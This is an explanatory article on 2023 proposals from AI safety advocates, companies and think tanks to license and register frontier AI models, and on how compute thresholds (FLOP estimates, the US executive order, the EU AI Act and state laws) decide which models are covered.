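# Licensing, registration and compute-threshold proposals from AI safety advocates in 2023

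## What was proposed in 2023, and by whom

Licensing, registration and compute-threshold proposals are plans for governments to control how companies build and release the most capable AI models. Advocates published the best-known plans in 2023, mostly with the United States in mind. The plans combined four parts, with varying emphasis on each. A trigger, usually an amount of computing power, would determine which models the rules covered. A register would let a public body know who was building such models or held the chips to do so. Developers would need a licence before training or releasing a covered model, and would be liable for any harm it caused.

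Some of the people who made these proposals worked for campaign groups that regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. Others worked for AI companies, universities and national security think tanks. By the autumn many of them were using similar language in their proposals, but they meant quite different things by it. Congress passed none of the proposals that year.

### How companies make a large model, and why timing matters

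A large language model starts as a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text, and software adjusts the parameters slightly after each round of predictions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that this fairly simple process produces surprisingly broad abilities, including translation, summarising and writing code. The most advanced models of the time needed thousands of specialised chips running for months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Engineers call the total amount of calculation the training compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Regulators are interested in training compute because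 models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can calculate it from the plans before training starts.

After training, the developer may fine-tune the model on narrower data and connect it to tools such as a search engine. It may also release the model, either as an online service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023, but running a finished one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build one.

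Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred. Anderljung and colleagues argue that waiting for harm is dangerous with frontier models, their term for highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For example, models turned out to solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. People also keep finding prompts that get around safeguards against misuse. Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. A court can punish whoever leaks a model but cannot recover the copies. Thieves could also take a model before its release, which is one reason some advocates wanted the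 rules to start with training.

The weak point in the 2023 proposals was the evidence of danger. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have severely dangerous capabilities, and they acknowledged a dispute over whether abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. They wanted regulation for models that did not exist yet. This does not defeat their argument, since a competent regulator takes time to build, but it does explain why so much of the year's disagreement was about timing.

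### Registration, certification, licences and liability

Registration, or notification, is the lightest duty. The developer tells a public body that a model exists, supplies specified facts about it, and continues its work. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) compared it with the registration of companies. In the version they described, it would be illegal to use, buy or sell an unregistered model, but a developer would only have to provide information to register one, not pass a test.

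Certification adds a judgement, because an auditor checks a model or a company against a standard and vouches for the result. Companies can seek certification voluntarily, though Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary schemes would be enough for frontier models. The Future of Life Institute wanted to require accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before they could be deployed. This is very close to licensing, and the main difference is whether a private auditor or the state makes the decision.

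A licence is government permission that a developer must have before acting, and the government can attach conditions to it or revoke it. A development licence covers training, and a deployment licence covers release. Aviation, drug manufacturing and banking all use some form of licensing.

Liability applies after harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful beforehand. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, as they would in an ordinary negligence case. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, which matters when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it.

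### From the pause letter to the executive order

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. Although the signatories did not ask for licences, they outlined several other measures for governments that appeared in later proposals, including new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability.

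*Policymaking in the Pause* followed on 12 April and expanded on the list with seven recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Big suppliers of high-performance computing parts and cloud computing would follow know-your-customer rules, which require them to check who their customers are, and firmware in the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. National agencies would set a threshold for oversight, following a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek. Developers of general-purpose systems would face strict liability. The condition on compute is the hardest to classify because the institute did not specify whether an official would have to approve the risk assessment or merely receive it. The rule would in effect be a development licence if approval were required,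 and a filing duty if not.

The most prominent call explicitly for a licence came from a company, OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Altman proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models. The law firm Pillsbury named Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's testimony with another appearance two years later, when he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

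Nobody had paused, meanwhile. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained of "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

Proposals became more technical in responses to two federal consultations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, received more than 1,400 responses to its consultation on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, supported licensing in its response. Elsewhere, in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, it backed better liability law and scrutiny of how companies develop their systems, ideas it adopted from the AI Now Institute, which is better known for work on present-day harms. The AI company Anthropic (2023) suggested a confidential government registry where developers would list large training runs in advance. The White House Office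 of Science and Technology Policy ran the other consultation. In its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked for compulsory reports of training runs above a threshold.

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, with 24 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim, so the paper cannot be taken as the position of their employers. Anderljung and colleagues named three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one possible way to secure compliance, which they would reserve for the highest-risk activities.

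Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, wanted a bill in Congress at once. On 28 August he announced a new advocacy group in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023). The Center for AI Policy had a team of three and initial money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It proposed legislation for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. Its founders called this a "stop button for AI". They reasoned that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe development for several years, and that a government could do so only if it had already secured the computing resources, understood the risks and prepared to close projects. They also told policymakers explicitly that they were worried about extinction.

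In a second recruiting post that autumn, the Center for AI Policy (2023) dropped the phrase "stop button" and spoke of building government capacity "to safeguard AI development". Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, criticized the group's draft definition of frontier AI. One complained that it would cover nearly every large language model of the previous six months. Someone replying on the group's behalf conceded that probably no current model was capable of catastrophe, but defended the broad definition because the licensing authority needed legal power over any model that might be capable of it.

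On 8 September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, announced a framework for an AI law, headed by a licensing regime. Inside Global Tech (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". Two weeks later, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked for registration of large accumulations of computing resources and for deployment licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. In April it had asked for certificates rather than licences, and the senators' framework may have influenced the change. In October the institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, published a joint letter urging Congress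 to adopt a tiered licensing regime similar to the senators' and run by a federal body, according to the institute's newsletter *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The Future of Life Institute welcomed it as a "major first step towards regulation". The order instructed federal agencies and required reports from the developers of the largest models, but it did not create a licensing requirement.

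### Who asked for which part

The table covers the safety groups and *Frontier AI Regulation*. A dash means that the requests described above do not include that part. The Encode Justice row is based on the Future of Life Institute's summary of the joint letter.

| Proposer | Trigger | Register | Licence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and signatories, pause letter (March) | Halt on training beyond GPT-4 | Tracking of capable systems and large pools of compute | None; auditing and certification | Yes, form not specified |
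| Future of Life Institute, policy requests (April and September) | Large amounts of compute, no figure | Yes, for large accumulations of compute | Compulsory certification in April; deployment licence in September | Strict, with joint and several liability in some cases |
| Center for AI Policy (August to October) | Any of several tests, including model size, training cost and exam scores | Yes, for advanced chips | Yes, to develop or deploy | Strict, for severe harms |
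| Encode Justice, joint letter (October) | – | – | Yes, in tiers | – |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | Yes, for frontier systems | Yes, form not specified |
| Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Very large training compute, as a first approximation | Yes, with reporting | An option for deployment and perhaps development | Not one of the building blocks |

OpenAI, Microsoft and the think tanks are listed separately because none of them is a safety campaign group, and the two companies would be subject to the rules. OpenAI asked for the licensing agency that Altman proposed. Microsoft published its own policy agenda, which Toner and Fist counted among several useful contributions that were not yet "shovel-ready". Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, wanted a licensing regime that covered both the compute behind a model and its open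 release; Anderljung and colleagues quote him on this.

Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of CNAS recommended thresholds for frontier models, tracking of the data centres able to train them, and a regulator with power to enforce minimum standards, in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*. On liability, they only asked Congress to consider whether existing law was adequate. They wrote in a personal capacity, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. CSET's executive director told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body "to license AI software", according to CSET. Toner and Fist were more cautious after a series of summer workshops, to which Microsoft and OpenAI staff contributed technical advice. They thought a model registry could start but it was too early for training licences, because risk management was immature,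 agencies lacked expertise, and heavy duties would tempt developers to build systems just outside the rules. Toner was at the time an unpaid member of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

### A licence for later or a halt now

Some proposals with similar entries in the licence column disagreed substantially. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified. They favoured introducing licences once models began to threaten public safety on a large scale and milder rules looked inadequate. Companies that met the standards could then continue developing models.

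The signatories of the pause letter wanted developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which already existed, and to use the time to develop shared protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced efforts should at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and said that point had come. During such a pause, no company would be allowed to train a larger model, however good its safety plan.

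The Center for AI Policy wanted licensing and was also prepared to accept a long halt. In a memo of 18 October to the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory panel, Larsen (2023) proposed that regulators grant licences according to whether a company's safety and security measures were adequate for the anticipated risks. He also proposed that countries agree to prevent smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety techniques exist. Under both rules, a regulator might refuse the most ambitious applicants for years. The Future of Life Institute was in a similar position. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published a paper against developing superhuman general-purpose AI at all in the same month as the joint letter on licensing.

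The main disagreement seems to have been over how near the danger was, and what to do while nobody could measure it. In 2023 there was no agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. People who expected dangerous models to be several generations away could argue for delaying licensing, since a licensing office without tests would be guessing, while those who feared that the next model might be dangerous could argue for stopping development, because a licence would certify nothing. One participant in the LessWrong argument over the Center for AI Policy's draft suspected that the whole dispute was a proxy for this question, and that most critics of the draft's thresholds did not believe in the risk to begin with. Another answered that a badly drafted rule is a problem no matter who points it out. Both have a point, but better drafting could fix only the second complaint.

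## Compute thresholds: deciding which models are covered

A regulator that licenses training has to decide which models need a licence before those models exist, so it cannot test them for dangerous capabilities. Many of the advocates therefore used training compute as a stand-in for capability, and the White House and the European Union did the same in their own definitions.

### Why advocates chose compute

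*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, makes the case at length for using training compute to decide which models are covered. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and the amount can be measured without relying on judgement. Developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check the estimate once training is over. A high enough threshold also leaves out universities and small companies, which cannot afford the chips. CSET pointed out that a rule about models could also fit together with rules about computing infrastructure, because training compute relates directly to the underlying hardware.

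Compute also tracks capability, though only loosely. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows. These regular relationships are called scaling laws. Practical abilities improve more erratically. Early versions of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2×10^22 FLOP of training compute.

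Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such marking often measures what people care about, since a nearly right answer in mathematics is still wrong. Either way, a regulator who knew the compute behind a planned model could predict its loss fairly well, but could not reliably predict its ability to help someone make a weapon.

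### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

Engineers estimate the compute of a training run with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more. The formula omits some smaller computations. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

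GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (1.75×10^11) × (3×10^11), or about 3×10^23 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for two of Meta's open-weight models. The figure of two trillion tokens for Llama 2 comes from New America's *Responsible Use*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
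|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2×10^23 | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

Llama 2 70B has less than half as many parameters as GPT-3 but took more than twice as much compute to train, because Meta used far more text. Parameter counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a training run used.

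How long a training run takes depends on the speed of its chips, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total compute to the distance a car travels, which makes chip speed the speed of the car. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend part of a run waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of that speed in practice, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast, so the same numbers of chips would need about 116 days and 12 days. Training at lower numerical precision can be faster still.

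A run of 10^26 FLOP is hard to hide. With cooling and networking, each chip draws more than a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need more than 100 megawatts. A developer could try to avoid notice by using only 1,000 Blackwell chips, but the run would then take more than three years. At 10^24 FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would finish in 12 days. A low threshold is therefore much harder to enforce than a high one, even if both covered the same number of developers.

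### The numbers that governments and advocates picked

The safety groups mostly avoided compute figures in 2023, but the White House supplied one in its October executive order on AI. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly in words, quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful across many contexts. It also had to pose a serious risk to security, for example because it could help non-experts make biological weapons.

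Nobody could apply that description mechanically, so the order added an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to report to the government until President Trump revoked the order.

According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had reached 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that models above it pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the European regime covers more models, and more kinds of harm, than any US state law.

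| Date | Proposal or law | Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | More powerful than GPT-4 | Proposal only |
| April 2023 | Future of Life Institute, *Policymaking in the Pause* | Compute threshold, with no figure | Proposal only |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | Very large training compute, as a first approximation | Proposal only |
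| August 2023 | Center for AI Policy | Any one of several tests of exam score, size, cost and data | Replaced by the group's later version |
| October 2023 | US executive order | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | In force |
| By July 2024 | Center for AI Policy, model legislation | 10^26 FLOP for full licensing, lighter duties below | Proposal only |
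| August 2024 | California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute costs | Vetoed |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; strictest rules only for developers with $500 million in revenue | In force |
| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

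The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. American lawmakers have thus settled on this figure even though, as Maldonado complains, it has no strong technical basis. It was a guess at how much compute the next generation of models would use.

### The dispute over the Center for AI Policy's definition

The Center for AI Policy proposed a more elaborate definition in August 2023. Its draft classed a model as frontier AI, which needed a licence, if it met any one of several tests. These included scoring 70% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and training on more than 1 trillion tokens. The draft also set thresholds for parameters and training cost. Larsen gave the parameter threshold as 70 billion in one reply, while a critic gave it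 as 80 billion elsewhere. The critics discussed a cost threshold of $10 million.

Larsen based the exam-score threshold on Llama 2, which scored 68.9% and which anyone could already download. He argued that there was little point in controlling weaker models when users could switch to Llama 2. He thought it plausible that someone could develop a model above that level into something dangerous. He expected better open-weight models to appear before any law passed, and was willing to raise the threshold when they did.

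The token test was easy for the critics on LessWrong to attack. Llama, Falcon, MPT, Qwen and StarCoder all met it, and none of them was near the frontier. The smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula took about 8×10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 three years earlier. On H100 chips rented at an assumed $2 an hour, with the same 40% efficiency as before, that training would cost about $120,000. Under the same assumptions, the $10 million cost test corresponds to about 7×10^24 FLOP, almost a hundred times as much. A model had to meet only one test on the list, so the token test alone was enough to cover the small Llama 2 model.

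The exam-score threshold also drew criticism. One critic said that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 had already passed 70%, and called them "laughably far from threats". Someone else pointed out that 70% was about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Scores also depend on how the tester words the questions. GPT-4 had reached 89% with careful prompting and with errors in the test corrected. Exam scores pose a more basic problem for a licence to train, because nobody can measure a model's score before training it.

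Much of the anger was about whether the group had been candid in saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics answered that a search for Llama 2 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 models, each of which might need government review. Larsen changed the wording to say that the rules would cover only a few laboratories "and people working with their models". He argued that most AI development involves small systems such as image classifiers and weather forecasting. The critics accepted the new wording but still disputed the implication that few developers would be affected, because many thousands of people were working with those models.

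Larsen also made concessions on the draft. He removed the token test, promised to exempt existing open-weight models, and planned a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would have to report but would not need a licence. Clearly harmless models that fell within the definition would get a fast-track exemption. He still held that officials needed legal authority over any model that might be dangerous, but wrote that this did not mean restricting all of them.

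That reply is reasonable, but authority over thousands of models has drawbacks even if officials rarely use it. One critic predicted that an agency with so many applications would either examine each one and become hated, or become a rubber stamp. A fast track would make the agency less hated but more likely to approve models without scrutiny. The breadth was also partly deliberate. Larsen worried that if governments stopped frontier development, people would continue from the best open-weight model, so he wanted officials to have the power to keep that model from improving. Critics who blamed the breadth on careless drafting were right about the token test, but a narrower draft would still have restricted new open-weight models near the frontier.

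The group's later model legislation set a much higher threshold, requiring a full licence only at 10^26 FLOP. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* put its training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate above. Under the model legislation, Meta would have had to register Llama 3.1 beforehand and run basic benchmark tests. In August 2023 the group had set its exam-score threshold just above Llama 2, whose largest version took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the point at which a developer needed a full licence had risen more than a hundredfold in under a year.

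### Better algorithms and a fixed line

A fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year, because researchers find better ways to train. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this progress. If better algorithms double the effect of each operation every d years, then after t years a run of C operations matches a run of C × 2^(t/d) operations with the old methods. With a doubling every year, the multiplier after ten years is 1,024, so 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took about 10^27. A LessWrong reader used this calculation to argue to the Center for AI Policy that any threshold low enough to be safe later would soon affect a large number of developers.

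The actual rate may be faster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles about every nine months. If that rate has held since the executive order of October 2023, algorithms have become nearly twenty times as efficient, and a developer in December 2026 could match what 10^26 FLOP would have achieved then with about 5×10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The estimate is rough because averages of this kind hide large differences between tasks, but even half that rate would leave a fixed threshold badly out of date within a decade.

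Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of dangerous capability, the threshold should fall, because developers will need less and less compute to reach that level. One reader suggested halving it every year. If the aim is to watch only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise, because the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

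Maldonado wants the second kind of rule, in which the definition follows the frontier. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* offers some support for this, arguing that if responsible developers reach a new capability first, there is time to prepare defences before everyone else can have it. That works only if defences exist. Someone who fears that a model of a given strength could escape all control would not be reassured that other models have since become stronger. The Center for AI Policy seems to have reasoned this way when it wanted an expert agency to adapt the definition as dangerous systems became cheaper to build.

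Another reader proposed setting the threshold in effective compute, which would deal with the drift directly. But officials would then have to estimate how much better one company's methods are than another's, and companies keep those methods secret. Raw compute was attractive because nobody had to make such estimates. The EU's Act has a more modest solution, which is to let the European Commission amend the threshold, with algorithmic and hardware efficiency as stated reasons. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

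### Reasoning models and distillation

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming, and improved further when given more time to think. This thinking uses inference compute, the calculation a model performs when someone uses it, which thresholds based on training don't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this a serious problem for compute thresholds. They observe that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

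*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were assuming that larger training runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. This was partly right, though large runs continued, and by Maldonado's account xAI's Grok 3 became the first model past 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. But a threshold can miss a capable model even while the largest runs keep growing. A regulator also cannot know in advance how much computing time a future user will pay for when running a model.

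Distillation opens another gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The small model may fall well below a threshold that the large one exceeds, despite having similar abilities. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models for this reason, but legislators removed the provision in the March 2026 amendments, when they adopted California's language. The gap is widest when one company distils another's model, since the company doing the distilling may never have trained a large model itself.

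### What counts as training

Definitions of training compute differ. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act counts all compute intended to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that another model produces for training. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 FLOP.

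Suppose a company plans a final training run of 9×10^25 FLOP and spends another 2×10^25 on synthetic data. The model stays below 10^26 on the usual count but reaches 1.1×10^26 under the European method, which includes the synthetic data. When the first thresholds appeared, people believed pre-training used about 99% of the compute, so the difference seemed to matter little. By 2025, industry estimates cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put the share used by later stages at 10 to 20%, and many observers expected it to grow.

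They list several harder cases. Large runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so the developer may repeat some of the work. An experimental technique may use a lot of compute without improving anything. A future model might keep learning after release, so that every use of it would arguably count as training. Or a company might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with much less compute. It is unclear whether the new model should also be covered, or what should happen if human researchers contributed half of the discovery.

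Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that legislators could answer each of these questions, but they worry that different states would answer differently and that companies would arrange their accounts to stay just below the line. Regulators would then have to audit training practices to find out, at considerable expense and without making anyone safer. This objection is fair, but it applies to any precise threshold, including tax thresholds, which governments manage. It is more serious here because training methods can change between legislative sessions.

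### A filter, or a measure of danger

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker argued that thresholds as governments were using them were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also argued that people who rely on a fixed number overestimate their ability to predict which capabilities will appear at which scale.

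Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already defended thresholds that year, while agreeing that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use compute as an initial filter, not as the sole basis for deciding on safety measures. A model above the threshold would undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine what the developer had to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and also calls for a mechanism to update the threshold.

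The effect of wrongly covering a harmless model depends on the duty that follows. A reporting duty means some paperwork for the developer, while a licensing duty could mean months of delay. The defence of thresholds as a filter is therefore stronger for the executive order than for the licensing proposals of 2023, unless the licensing office can clear harmless models quickly. The defence also handles false alarms better than omissions, because officials can release a model after a closer look but will never examine a distilled or heavily reasoning model that stays under the threshold. CSET thought thresholds were unlikely to be a complete solution over the longer term. The think tank Third Way, in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, called compute a workable proxy but wanted definitions that focus on capability and change with it.

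The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found only two models from 2020 above 10^23 FLOP and more than 40 released in 2023. At the end of March 2024 there were still few at 10^25 or more. For the US threshold of 10^26, Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A specialised agency could manage 30 models, but 200 would probably include many that were years behind the frontier, and an agency short of technical staff would have less time for the ones that mattered.

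Regulating models for their dangerous capabilities, regardless of how developers made them, would be better in principle, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write such a rule yet. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to gather the evidence that would settle this. Dangerous properties would also tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A rule that applied only after someone had found them could not be used to require a licence to train.

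### Regulating large companies instead of models

In 2023, one LessWrong reader told the Center for AI Policy to stop defining models. If the aim was to put the big laboratories under common oversight, the reader argued, the law could cover any organisation with a compute budget of more than $100 million for AI research. The reader said OpenAI had spent more than $400 million on compute in 2022, so the rule would have covered the big laboratories but not hobbyists.

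Ball and Ramakrishnan developed this idea in 2025, proposing that frontier regulation apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. American law already works this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly but the companies selling them change less. They estimated that five to ten US firms were building frontier systems. A spending test would cover such a firm whether it improved its models through larger runs, reinforcement learning or a method not yet invented, and regulators would not have to decide which failed runs count.

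The duties could also extend beyond individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention protecting secret algorithms and monitoring for employees who might sabotage safety systems. They don't specify how strict the rules should be, so their trigger would suit either a licensing or a reporting regime. They also keep a secondary role for rules about models and uses.

A spending test would require accountants to decide how much of a cloud company's budget is AI research, which is not obviously easier than counting operations. It could also miss a small company that makes a dangerous product on a modest budget by distilling someone else's model. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments to a panel on frontier AI policy in California, preferred compute thresholds for the time being, combined with other measures, although they conceded that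 such thresholds go out of date. If training requires a licence, officials using a company-based trigger would still have to decide which of a covered company's many training runs need permission, and compute is the obvious way to sort them.

The state laws combine the two approaches. In California a developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the strictest rules apply only if it also has $500 million in revenue. New York and Illinois have followed. The combination excludes a large retailer that trains a small model, and it exempts a small company that trains a large one from the strictest rules. It still does not cover capable models below the threshold, because a company whose models all stay under 10^26 FLOP is not covered however much it earns.

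Revenue also differs from spending. An established company usually has plenty of both, but a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and spend it on chips before it sells anything. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would face only California's lighter duties, while the kind of spending test Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover it in full.

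## Registers of models, developers and chips

The least a government can demand for models above a compute threshold is information about them. In 2023 people used "registration" for several duties that fall on different companies. With a register of models, developers tell a public body what they have built. With a register of chips, buyers and sellers report who owns the hardware that could train models above the threshold. Under know-your-customer rules, cloud companies identify who is renting that hardware and report the worrying cases.

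In July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed the model register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Gillian Hadfield, an academic who studies law and technology, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. In October, the Center for AI Policy called for a chip register in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The same month, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the customer checks in much more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

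| | Model register | Chip register | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of models at or above roughly GPT-4's level | Parties to a sale of high-performance AI chips | Cloud companies, about their largest AI customers |
| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | At each change of owner | Before the customer crosses a compute threshold, with monitoring afterwards |
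| Which facts | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | The new owner; other details left open | Identity, owners, directors, purpose, pattern of use |
| Who sees them | A secure government office | A government oversight body | The cloud company; the government only in high-risk cases |
| If nobody files | Deploying or using the model is illegal | Not specified | The customer can lose access |

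### Models

Hadfield and colleagues complained that governments knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess what their rivals were building. They wanted developers to describe each large model in confidence to a secure office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The parameters and the training data would stay with the company. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would face substantial penalties and could lose its registration.

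The EU AI Act, as then drafted, would have put details of such models in a public database and attached other duties to them. Hadfield and colleagues wanted neither the public database nor the other duties at that stage, though they described registration as groundwork for licences if licences proved necessary. They also thought existing laws, such as those on export controls, might allow the United States to begin registration without a new statute.

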